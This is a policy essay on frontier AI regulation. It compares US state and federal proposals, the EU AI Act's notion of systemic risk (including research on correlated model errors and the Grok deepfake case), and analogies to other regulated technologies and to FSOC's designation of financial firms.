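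None of these laws sets a safety standard. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes a "very light-touch approach" in which developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company can break the law by falling short of its own promises, so the less it promises, the more easily it complies. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years.

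Audits under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will be of limited help, because the auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework. A developer with a weak framework could still get a clean report. The auditor can see unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the developer and must describe any material departures from the requirements. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

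### How the mixed trigger works

The table uses four invented companies to show what difference the choice of trigger makes. It assumes that any model that used more than 10²⁶ operations cost more than $100 million to train.

| Developer | SB 1047 | $1 billion research trigger | Current state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab: revenue $5 billion, research $3 billion, model of 10²⁷ operations | Covered | Covered | All duties |
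| New lab: revenue $20 million, research $1.5 billion, model of 2 × 10²⁶ | Covered | Covered | Basic duties |
| Technology giant: revenue $80 billion, research $1.2 billion, model of 6 × 10²⁵ | Not covered | Covered | None |
| Biology firm: revenue $5 million, research $30 million, model of 10²⁴ | Not covered | Not covered | None |

The new lab has investors' money to build a very capable model but hardly any customers. It could spend two years using that model to develop better ones without having to publish a safety framework, because the state laws would treat it as large only if it belonged to a group with enough revenue. Revenue is a good measure of whether a company can afford paperwork. A spending trigger deals with this lab better because revenue is a poor measure of whether research is dangerous, especially if the danger lies in models that nobody outside the company has used.

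The state laws don't cover the technology giant because they require both size and compute. The European threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover its model. None of the rules in the table covers the biology firm, whose model could turn out to be the most dangerous of the four. In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators accept that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that this may require another law. The state's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

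These laws now cover some of the conduct that worries Ball and Ramakrishnan. A large developer must explain in its framework how it secures unreleased weights against its own staff and outsiders, how it manages internal use, and how its managers enforce the rules. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which would make it harder to abolish an important safety check in secret. But the framework only has to cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so hundreds of smaller models working together could fall outside it. The security provision also covers only weights and doesn't mention training methods.

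Three state laws can affect the whole country, because a developer is unlikely to keep its best model out of California, New York and Illinois. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national standard. Illinois also stopped its cities and counties from regulating AI, just as members of Congress now want to stop the states from regulating it.

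### From model or use to state or federal

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use and deploy the models.

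Under this draft, which government may make a rule would depend on whether the rule concerns a model or its use. A state could require a city to tell job applicants that it uses AI, but could not tell a developer how to train the model behind the hiring tool. Trahan's office cited California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data as a law that would lapse.

Other cases would be harder. A state might ban companies from offering children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. That rule covers deployment, but the most reliable way to comply might be to retrain the model. Another state might let hospitals use only models that their developers had tested for certain medical errors. The law would formally bind hospitals, but developers would have to change what they do before release. Courts would have to decide which of these laws really regulate development, in lawsuits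 between large companies and states. The EU's new ban on systems that generate sexual images raises the same difficulty.

The draft would replace the state frontier laws with similar federal standards. It would require companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks, define catastrophic risk using the state laws' figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and allow penalties of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could still enforce the standards. Trahan's office preferred to say that the draft would "federalize" the state laws. Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former congressman, objected that it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum and called preemption a "generational mistake".

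There is a reasonable case for a single federal rule on training, because a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. Fifty different rules for the same training run would be hard to follow and would not make the model much safer. But if Congress stopped the states from regulating development and then passed weak rules, nobody would regulate it properly. ARI would allow preemption only once a strong federal law was in place, and only for specific functions such as testing models for catastrophic risks. Illinois instead lets developers comply by following a federal law, provided that law is at least substantially equivalent on incident reporting, managing catastrophic risk and independent audits.

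### The bills in Congress

On 23 July 2026 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill combines a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations with duties that increase with the developer's size. Large developers would publish frameworks and report incidents. The largest would also have to hire independent, government-licensed organisations for ongoing assessments of their safety measures. Illinois, by contrast, requires auditors to have relevant expertise but not a licence.

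An under secretary in the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules and could adjust the thresholds without a new statute. This would make the thresholds easier to update than California's, but would also give companies a reason to lobby the department. State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports.

A group of senators has discussed going further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing a Reuters report, describes a draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar that would require developers of the most advanced models to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. In effect, it would create a duty of care similar to the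 one Newsom had vetoed, with stronger enforcement. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear which models the law would cover or how many state laws would survive.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks and published her own principles in October. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), she wants the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to set safety standards for frontier models, including open ones. Government and outside experts would test the models continuously. Her principles also address the use of AI in "consequential decisions", so they would let Congress regulate both models and their uses.

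### Restrictions on particular models

At the start of June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models, without waiting for Congress to legislate. ARI reports that in the same month the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls this a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme".

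Under this approach, officials dealt with particular models by name, so they did not need to use training compute or revenue as a proxy for danger. They could also respond to an ability that no legislator had foreseen. But a developer planning a release could not look up what would cause the government to intervene or how to satisfy officials. Outsiders had no rule they could use to check whether the government was treating competitors alike. ARI wants a clearly defined procedure for restricting a model, and the Senate draft would provide part of one by making it possible to go to court.

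As of December 2026, Congress has not passed any of these proposals, and only California's law is in force among the three state laws. From 1 January 2027, a large developer selling a frontier model nationwide will have to file disclosure statements in New York and Illinois and report serious incidents to all three states.

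## The case that systemic risk is real but wrongly defined

The American state laws leave out harm that builds up through thousands of small decisions, such as unfair hiring decisions. Hacker and colleagues think the law should cover such harm and that "systemic risk" is a good name for it. They would keep the EU's category but stop tying it to the most advanced models.

### Four criteria and four levels

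After comparing definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, Hacker and colleagues settled on four criteria: scale, collective harm, irreversibility and complexity. Hiring tools can illustrate all four. Applicants with foreign-sounding names can still apply elsewhere if one employer's tool marks them down, but if most employers' tools do so, the harm has scale. It becomes collective, or greater than the sum of the individual losses, if a whole group disappears from a profession and its younger members stop training for it. Part of the harm is irreversible because rejected applicants cannot get back their lost years, even if employers correct the tools within days. Complexity means that effects spread in ways nobody can fully predict, for instance if developers train the next tools on the employers' past decisions.

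The paper also describes four levels at which systemic risk can arise:

- A single model, when many products depend on it. A bias in a leading language model can turn up in hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time.
- Several models that fail together. Banks might use trading models that learned from similar data and all sell during the same fall in prices.
- A model combined with a platform. A social network can spread a model's harmful output to millions of people.
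- A model combined with an institution. A police force might use a model that learned from biased records to decide where to send officers, and so entrench the bias.

Testing models individually could reveal the language model's bias, but probably not the danger from the trading models, each of which might behave sensibly by itself. Hacker and colleagues' main objection to the Act's definition is therefore that it leaves out how models interact.

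### Whether different models make the same mistakes

The interaction view is more persuasive if models from different companies tend to fail together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models' answers to another 12,032. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

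In the set with 71 models, every question had three wrong answers, so two models that both got a question wrong would agree a third of the time if they picked at random. The models agreed 60 percent of the time. In the other set, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong.

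When models agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict, part of the agreement may come from the questions. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and students who fail an exam often choose the same ones. But the cause hardly matters to someone who wants a second opinion, because a model that shares the first one's errors is unlikely to catch them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but the correct answer was often outvoted.

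Computer code shows a similar pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that, across twelve models and 224 programming problems, a majority vote of five programs gave less than half the gain in reliability that independent errors would have allowed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that a difference in provider or architecture is only weak evidence that two models will fail independently. A hospital that buys its main and backup systems from different companies may therefore be less safe than it thinks.

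Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 language models rated 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions and each employer interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75 to the 20th power). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got no interview.

That figure doesn't show that the models treated those people unfairly. If 20 employers all wanted the same skills and judged them perfectly, they would all reject the same 75 percent of applicants and interview the rest. The better evidence of shared mistakes comes from 450 CV-job pairs that the researchers rated by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the gaps between each model's ratings and the human ones had a correlation of about 0.65. Counting those gaps as mistakes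 means treating the human ratings as correct, and the researchers admit that such ratings are subjective.

Correlated decisions may also do less damage than they seem. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the worry about "algorithmic monoculture" in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each employer and still leave society worse off than independent, less precise judgements. Raghavan has since become less worried. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan doubt that using one algorithm everywhere makes it more likely that some people lose every opportunity. Kim and colleagues cite a related argument by Peng and Garg that employers hire about as many workers either way, and that applicants with several offers gain more choice.

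If that is right, shared hiring models may change who gets a job without causing anything like a bank run. The excluded applicants could still have a serious complaint, but it would be more about unfairness than the breakdown of a system. The case for systemic risk looks stronger in trading, medical backups and computer security, where people count on one safeguard to work when another fails.

### Three readings of "specific to"

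Hacker and colleagues find three ways to read the AI Act's requirement that a systemic risk be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. The strictest requires a kind of risk that weaker models don't pose. That would exclude almost every risk, since older models can already help with disinformation and cyberattacks. A more moderate reading allows a kind of risk that weaker models also pose if advanced models make it much more likely or more severe. The loosest requires only that the risk come from an ability that advanced models have, such as writing text, even if weaker models share it.

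| Risk | Kind of risk must be new | Risk must be much higher | Ability need only be present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Excluded | Included if advanced models help much more | Included |
| Invented facts | Excluded | Probably excluded | Included |
| Large-scale discrimination | Excluded | Disputed | Included |

Hacker and colleagues would prefer the loosest reading, but conclude that the law requires a much higher risk than that reading does. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and its preamble says systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities. The Commission's guidelines also treat ordinary models as lacking high-impact capabilities.

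The result is a test of marginal risk. Suppose the best models and much weaker ones all give dangerous medical advice in 5 percent of conversations. The harm could be enormous, but it wouldn't count as systemic because the rate is the same for both.

Invented facts fit the definition even less well, because better models usually invent fewer of them. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 test with rates of 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for GPT-4, both now very old. An advanced model's rarer mistakes might still do more harm if they are more convincing, but that would be hard to prove.

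The evidence on discrimination is mixed. Some training methods reduce open bias in larger models, but some studies find that subtler bias grows with model size. Hacker and colleagues think large-scale discrimination qualifies as a systemic risk, partly because advanced models are widely used. That argument is about reach, and a developer could fairly reply that the definition requires a risk specific to capabilities.

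They also argue that advanced capabilities alone should not put a model in the tier. They would leave out a model that had near-perfect safeguards and posed no systemic risk. The procedure for rebutting the presumption gives this view some support.

### Ageing models, markets and rights

Suppose a group of hospitals builds its triage software on one of the best models of 2025 and is still using it in 2028. The danger to patients is the same, but the model is now far behind the leaders, so its developer could ask to have it removed from the systemic-risk tier. Hacker and colleagues call this the moving-target problem. They add that if progress stalled, it would be unclear which models were the "most advanced".

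If the hospitals' model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, its developer would still have to argue that it should leave the category. Letting older models leave makes sense for some risks, since a hacker has little use for an old model when a better one is just as easy to get. But it makes no sense for risks that come from dependence, which may be greatest for older models because people have had years to build them into their work.

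Another objection is to the condition that a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. A model that spreads lies about a candidate could damage an election without any obvious effect on trade. Hacker and colleagues trace the condition to the Act's legal basis, the EU's power to harmonise rules for its internal market. For now they would interpret "market" to include the rights that EU law protects within it, and eventually delete the condition.

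This objection is probably the weakest. Palumbo (2026) points out in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* that the Digital Services Act has the same legal basis without the same wording, and expects little difference in practice because large harms to society usually affect the market too. Hacker and colleagues similarly argue that biased hiring also has an economic cost, because it puts the wrong people in jobs.

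Hacker and colleagues have a more serious complaint about fundamental rights. The AI Act's preamble lists the spread of discriminatory content as an example of systemic risk, as *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) shows, but the Code of Practice leaves discrimination out of its four compulsory risks. The Code elsewhere lists discrimination and invented facts among the model tendencies that may contribute to a systemic risk, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that this will be enough to make developers assess them properly.

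### The Digital Services Act as an alternative

Hacker and colleagues think the EU did better in the Digital Services Act (DSA), whose systemic-risk duties begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU. The DSA lists four groups of harms: illegal content; damage to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination; damage to public debate, elections and public security; and gender-based violence or harm to public health, minors and well-being.

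A platform with enough users must assess its risks at least once a year, reduce them and undergo an outside audit. It keeps these duties as long as it has that many users, even if its technology is dated. Nobody has to show an effect on the market or prove that smaller platforms don't cause the same harm.

The DSA's approach cannot simply replace the AI Act's, because the DSA covers harm that spreads among a platform's users, while the AI Act covers harm that passes from a model into the products built on it. For example, if a legal research tool invents court rulings, the DSA doesn't apply unless the tool is part of a very large platform or search engine.

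Under the AI Act's preamble, when a company builds a model into such a platform, regulators should presume that complying with the DSA also satisfies the matching AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it depends on the platform including the model in its DSA assessment.

### The Grok case

In late December 2025, the social network X added a feature that let people alter images with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Users soon discovered that Grok would undress real people in photographs. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that users made millions of sexualised images without consent, mainly of women and girls, and that Elon Musk's companies took weeks to bring the situation under control. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts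 the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

Hacker and colleagues call this a nearly perfect example of a risk from combining a model with a platform. Grok both made the images and put them in front of X's users, who could then copy the idea. The scale is obvious, and victims cannot make strangers delete their copies. The harm may also be collective if the threat of such images drives women out of public life.

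The AI Act's definition of systemic risk fits the case badly. Much less advanced image models can also undress people in photos, so the risk is hardly specific to the most advanced ones. Combining the model with X made the risk far worse, and testing the model alone would not have measured that.

The DSA fits much better because its list covers illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to minors. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission opened an investigation on 26 January into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. The Commission is also examining whether X should have sent it a special risk report beforehand.

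But the DSA had applied to X throughout and didn't prevent the harm. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, although she considers it either part of X's service or a closely related system. One report called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that Wired journalists still found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's website in June 2026, months after xAI announced restrictions. In early December the Commission's investigation was still open. A better definition of systemic risk evidently achieves little if a company can leave its riskiest product out of the assessment.

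The DSA's threshold of 45 million users also misses harm on smaller sites. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 46 women and four men to deepfake pornography, though for many of them the link was a search result or a page advertising an undressing tool. Eight, all women, appeared in sexual images that were still online. Most of this harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU, that have far fewer users than the threshold.

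EU lawmakers responded to such images by banning AI systems that make them, without relying on the idea of systemic risk. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Oregon and Virginia did not rely on systemic risk either when they sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, for allegedly misleading consumers about the safety of its AI. For a harm that nearly everyone agrees is wrong, a specific rule is simpler to apply than a duty to manage systemic risk. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible a day or so after the ban began, which is too soon to judge it.

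### Too vague to bind anyone?

Some critics object to the whole category of systemic risk, including the DSA's version. Rachel Griffin, whose work Hacker and colleagues review, argues that the AI Act mixes technical risk, social risk and uncertainty into one concept that is hard to measure. She also expects regulators, companies, campaigners and experts to struggle over its meaning, because turning broad values into precise duties involves political choices.

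Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario describe a "convergence problem" in which a computer scientist, a sociologist and a risk engineer could each study the same platform competently and reach incompatible conclusions about its systemic risks. Neither the regulator nor the company would have a principled way to choose among their conclusions. Congressional staff studying Continental Illinois could at least compare each bank's losses with its capital, but public debate has no equivalent of capital against which to measure harm.

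Palumbo thinks even the meaning of "system" is unclear. A risk might be systemic because it comes from a large technical system, or because it threatens a social system such as elections or the labour market. In the hiring example, a developer who takes the first view would count the applicants whose rights the tool violates. One who takes the second would ask whether the labour market still gives the whole group a fair chance, which requires quite different evidence. Palumbo assumes the law covers both but accepts that other interpretations are plausible.

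The political objection is that companies end up making choices that normally belong to legislators. Under the DSA, a platform might restrict legal posts because it considers them a danger to public debate. An AI developer makes a similar choice if it trains a model to avoid certain political topics to reduce the risk of manipulation. Palumbo calls such powers "quasi-regulatory" and notes that companies have an interest in choosing whatever is commercially convenient. EU case law limits how far legislators can delegate political choices, and Palumbo wants lawyers to examine whether the systemic-risk duties exceed those limits.

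Regulators gain power too. In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's endless supply of new videos could put people into "autopilot mode" and breached the DSA. TikTok calls the findings "categorically false" and could face a fine of up to 6 percent of its parent company's turnover (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The DSA's preamble mentions behavioural addiction, so TikTok had some warning, but it had no way to look up how much scrolling was too much.

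The critics are right that these duties leave a lot to negotiation, but vague duties can still bind companies when another rule makes the harm clear. X, for example, knew that images of child abuse are illegal. The vagueness matters much more for risks such as damage to public debate, where people disagree about what counts as harm. The Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, which are much more definite. Even that fine faces a legal challenge, which the US government plans to join, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

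### Defending the narrow definition

Legal terms don't have to match scientific ones. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1893 that the tomato was a vegetable for customs purposes, although botanists classify it as a fruit. A defender of the AI Act can make the same argument about "systemic risk". Bankers may use the term differently, but developers only need to know when the law applies to them and what they must do.

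*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) condenses the tier's extra duties into a fairly short list. A company can count the operations used to train a model and secure its servers without first deciding what society needs in order to function.

The narrow definition also covers dangers that the DSA's threshold of 45 million users would miss. As Palumbo notes, a model can fall within the AI Act's tier even if it has few customers. A model with 500 users would still be dangerous if it could help one of them design a pathogen.

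Hacker and colleagues accept part of this defence. They think a law may reasonably limit its duties to large companies, or to models above a certain level of compute or capability, to spare small firms and concentrate enforcement. They want the Act to present this openly as a policy choice, without implying that other models pose no systemic risk.

The defence of the definition works well for notification and security, but not for risk assessment. Developers have a duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so the definition affects what they have to look for. If a regulator suspects that a developer has poor security, it can inspect the security. If it suspects that the developer has ignored a bias in its model, it must first show that the bias is specific to advanced capabilities, and the developer can point to a weaker model with the same bias.

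The Act's wording can also exclude a danger its drafters clearly had in mind. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a biological model, meets many of the Act's criteria for systemic risk. But the systemic-risk tier covers only general-purpose models, and the Act doesn't make clear whether a biological model is general enough to qualify.

A wider definition would also have problems. Hacker and colleagues apply their four criteria to discrimination, invented facts and the environmental damage from AI's use of energy and water, and conclude that all three are systemic risks. The criteria include no figures, so a developer could not easily tell which large harms it might safely ignore. Griffin's and Palumbo's objections would then apply even more strongly.

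Lawmakers could instead keep the narrow duties, give them a plainer name such as "dangerous capabilities", and deal separately with society's dependence on shared models.

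## What the analogies to other technologies show

The debate over AI models has borrowed both the term "systemic risk" and its analogies from other industries. People who want to regulate applications compare a model to an electric motor or a computer, while some who want to regulate models compare it to explosives. In most of these industries, the law regulates both the product and its use, so the analogies support either side less clearly than they seem to.

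### Motors and computers

Andrew Ng compared AI models to electric motors in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a 2024 letter attacking California's SB 1047. An electric motor can go into a blender, an electric vehicle, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argued that if the law made motor makers liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. That might reduce the number of guided bombs, but it would also eliminate blenders and dialysis machines. Nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor, so he wanted lawmakers to regulate the blender and, where necessary, ban certain munitions.

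Ng argued against a stricter rule than the one California's legislature passed, which did not make developers liable for everything people did with their models.

The law also requires more of motor makers than the analogy implies. The United States and the EU both set minimum energy efficiency for many electric motors, whatever machine they end up in. And under the usual American rule, a component maker must pay for harm caused by a defect in the component. It generally doesn't have to pay when a sound component ends up in a dangerous product, unless it took a substantial part in designing that product. By this standard, a model that invents court rulings resembles a faulty motor. The analogy works much better for a model that writes a polite email for a fraudster, which resembles a sound motor in a bomb.

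Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse with trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Ng makes the same point in *TIME*, adding that a pencil maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use its pencils to write illegal speech.

The law mostly judges computers by how they are used, and punishes the hacker instead of the manufacturer. But many colour copiers and image-editing programs, though general-purpose tools, block the copying of banknotes. This safeguard has almost no effect on honest users because hardly any of them need to copy money. American export rules have also long restricted the most powerful computers and chips based on their calculating speed, without waiting to see what a foreign buyer does with them. Ordinary computers kept reaching those limits. In 1999, Apple advertised a desktop computer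 as a weapon because it was fast enough to fall under the rules.

### Explosives, medicines and aircraft engines

In *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, replied to Ng that explosives also have good and bad uses, yet there are rules on how companies make and distribute them, who can buy them and what sellers must report. He accused Ng of wanting an "absolute free pass" for AI, which was unfair because Ng supported laws against particular applications, such as sexual deepfakes.

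Marcus is right about explosives. In the United States, makers and dealers need a federal licence, buyers generally need a licence or permit, and anyone who discovers a theft from their stock must report it within 24 hours. These rules apply before anyone uses the explosives. But explosives have only a few uses, such as mining and demolition, and most people never need them, which weakens the analogy.

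Ammonium nitrate may be a better comparison, because it is both a common fertiliser and a bomb ingredient. EU law stops members of the public from buying it above a certain strength, lets farmers keep using it, and requires sellers to report suspicious transactions. The equivalent for AI would be to leave most of a model's abilities open to everyone and check the identity of people who want the most dangerous ones.

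Medicines need approval before sale, and the regulator approves each one for stated uses. Thalidomide shows why both the drug and its use matter. Doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused thousands of birth defects. In 1998 American regulators approved the same drug for a complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women.

A drug company can run a trial because it knows which illness it hopes to treat. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, so a regulator could plausibly approve one for reading X-rays but would struggle to approve it for everything. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, and that a medicine on the market doesn't usually become riskier because of something its maker does later. An AI developer may change the model behind its chatbot every few weeks.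 A model with published weights is more like a drug in this respect, because the developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded, though those people can.

Aircraft engines are the hardest comparison for Ng's argument, because an aircraft engine is also a motor. Regulators certify it separately, before it goes into any aircraft. Its maker must show, among other things, that the engine can withstand sucking in birds and that its casing will contain a broken fan blade. The aircraft maker must still show that the engine works safely in that aircraft. The AI Act similarly divides duties between the model's developer and the company that builds a high-risk system.

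The comparison is weaker for the tests. Engineers know what an engine is for and, from decades of experience, how engines fail. Nobody has a comparable list of failures for a model that can write poetry, run a company's accounts and search for flaws in software.

### How American law designates financial firms

Banking is a closer match because its regulators have spent more than a decade arguing over whether to regulate companies or activities. Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in 2010 after the financial crisis. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and the heads of the main financial regulators sit on it.

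Banks automatically come under stricter US federal rules once their assets pass a threshold, originally $50 billion and now generally $250 billion. For other financial companies, such as insurers, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) decides case by case. The AI Act uses both methods, with a numerical threshold for most models and a decision by the Commission for the rest.

The Federal Register (2026) sets out the test for these other companies. At least two-thirds of FSOC's voting members, including the Treasury secretary, must find that a company could threaten the country's financial stability, either because it might get into serious financial trouble or because its size, connections or mix of activities are dangerous in themselves. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company and sets standards for it, including borrowing limits and a plan for winding it up if it fails.

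FSOC's 2012 guidance, quoted in the later court case over MetLife, described three ways in which trouble at one company could spread:

- **Exposure:** people and firms that lent to the company or invested in it lose so much that they get into trouble too.
- **Asset sales:** the company sells its holdings in a hurry, which pushes down prices and hurts other firms with similar holdings.
- **Critical services:** the company stops providing something that its customers need and cannot easily get elsewhere.

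The last of these resembles what would happen if thousands of hospitals relied on one AI model and it stopped working. None of the three depends on how advanced the company's technology is.

FSOC designated four companies under this power: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential Financial and MetLife. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2016), only MetLife challenged its designation in court. GE Capital instead sold most of its business, and FSOC released it in 2016. This was arguably a success for designation, since GE Capital made itself less dangerous to escape it.

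### The MetLife ruling

FSOC told MetLife in July 2013 that it was under review. Over the next year its staff met with the company 12 times, and MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages of material. In December 2014 the council voted 9–1 to designate it. In 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, cancelled the designation on two grounds in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*.

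The first was that FSOC had departed from its own guidance without admitting it. The guidance said the council would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher's (2016) summary of the ruling, FSOC instead assumed MetLife would fail and asked what would follow. Collyer also found that FSOC had changed its interpretation of a threat to financial stability. Under the guidance, such a threat had to be severe enough to do significant damage to the broader economy.

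Collyer's second ground was that FSOC had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. She ruled that a regulator cannot reasonably count only the benefits of its decision. Nobody could have calculated the cost precisely, though, because the Federal Reserve hadn't yet written the standards MetLife would have to meet.

The Constitutional Accountability Center (2017) argued in an appeal brief that FSOC was right to consider what distress at MetLife would do to the country rather than how likely it was. This argument has some merit, because a company's failure can be very unlikely but still disastrous if it happens, and regulators are bad at predicting which companies will fail. But if likelihood doesn't matter at all, almost any very large company qualifies as a systemic risk.

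The same problem arises with AI. A regulator could ask whether a model is likely to help someone make a biological weapon, or only how bad it would be if it did. The AI Act's definition of risk includes probability, so a developer has a good argument that likelihood matters. FSOC had to build a case against MetLife, but under the Act a developer above the compute threshold has to make the case for leaving the systemic-risk tier, which spares the Commission some of that work.

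### From firms to activities and back

The government appealed against the ruling but gave up in 2018. By the end of that year FSOC had released the other three companies as well. It has since rewritten its guidance twice and proposed a third version:

| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of action | None fixed | Activities before firms | None fixed | Activities before firms |
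| Cost-benefit analysis | Not included | Required | Dropped | Required |
| Likelihood that the firm gets into trouble | Vulnerability considered | Required | Dropped | Required |
| Harm that counts as a threat | Significant damage to the economy | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's support for the economy | Severe damage to the economy |

In the 2019 version, FSOC answered the judge's complaints about cost and likelihood and tried to solve a problem with singling out companies. Suppose five insurers all make the same kind of risky loan. If FSOC designates one of them, that insurer bears extra costs while its four competitors carry on as before. Under the new guidance, FSOC would first ask the insurers' existing regulators to deal with the loans at all five, reasoning that those regulators usually know the companies and products better. It expected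 to designate companies only in rare cases, such as when no regulator had power over the dangerous activity.

By 2023, under a new administration, the council thought these steps had made its power almost unusable. FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) objected that the council would have to wait for other regulators while a danger grew. It also argued that nobody can usefully estimate the benefit of preventing a crisis, because crises are unpredictable. It added that assessing a company's chance of failure could cause the failure, since lenders who heard about it might all pull out their money. The new guidance put designation on an "equal footing" with FSOC's other powers, without making it the default.

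The current administration wants to reverse that. In December 2025 the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) called designation "misguided from the start" and a potential weapon for punishing companies (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC Chair Speaks on Potential Revisions to FSOC’s Non-Bank Designation Guidance*, 2025). The March 2026 proposal largely restores the 2019 approach but also responds to some of the 2023 objections. FSOC could ask another regulator in writing for a plan by a set date, which should make it harder for that regulator to do nothing. The council would also study what might cause a company to fail, without having to declare failure likely. The council was still working on the final text in July (U.S. Treasury, *READOUT*, 2026), and no final version seems to have appeared since.

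These changes have had little effect on which companies are covered. According to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*, MetLife was the last company FSOC designated. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a group of government inspectors, found that the committee responsible for designations didn't meet between December 2019 and July 2024. Its charter required quarterly meetings, but the council hadn't selected any companies for it to discuss.

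### What carries over from banking

Financial law supports the AI Act's approach less clearly than the shared term "systemic risk" suggests. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) designates companies, so the precedent supports rules based on the developer better than rules triggered by a single model. The factors it considers are mostly about how much a company borrows, how connected it is to other firms and how much others depend on it, which a test of a model's abilities would not reveal.

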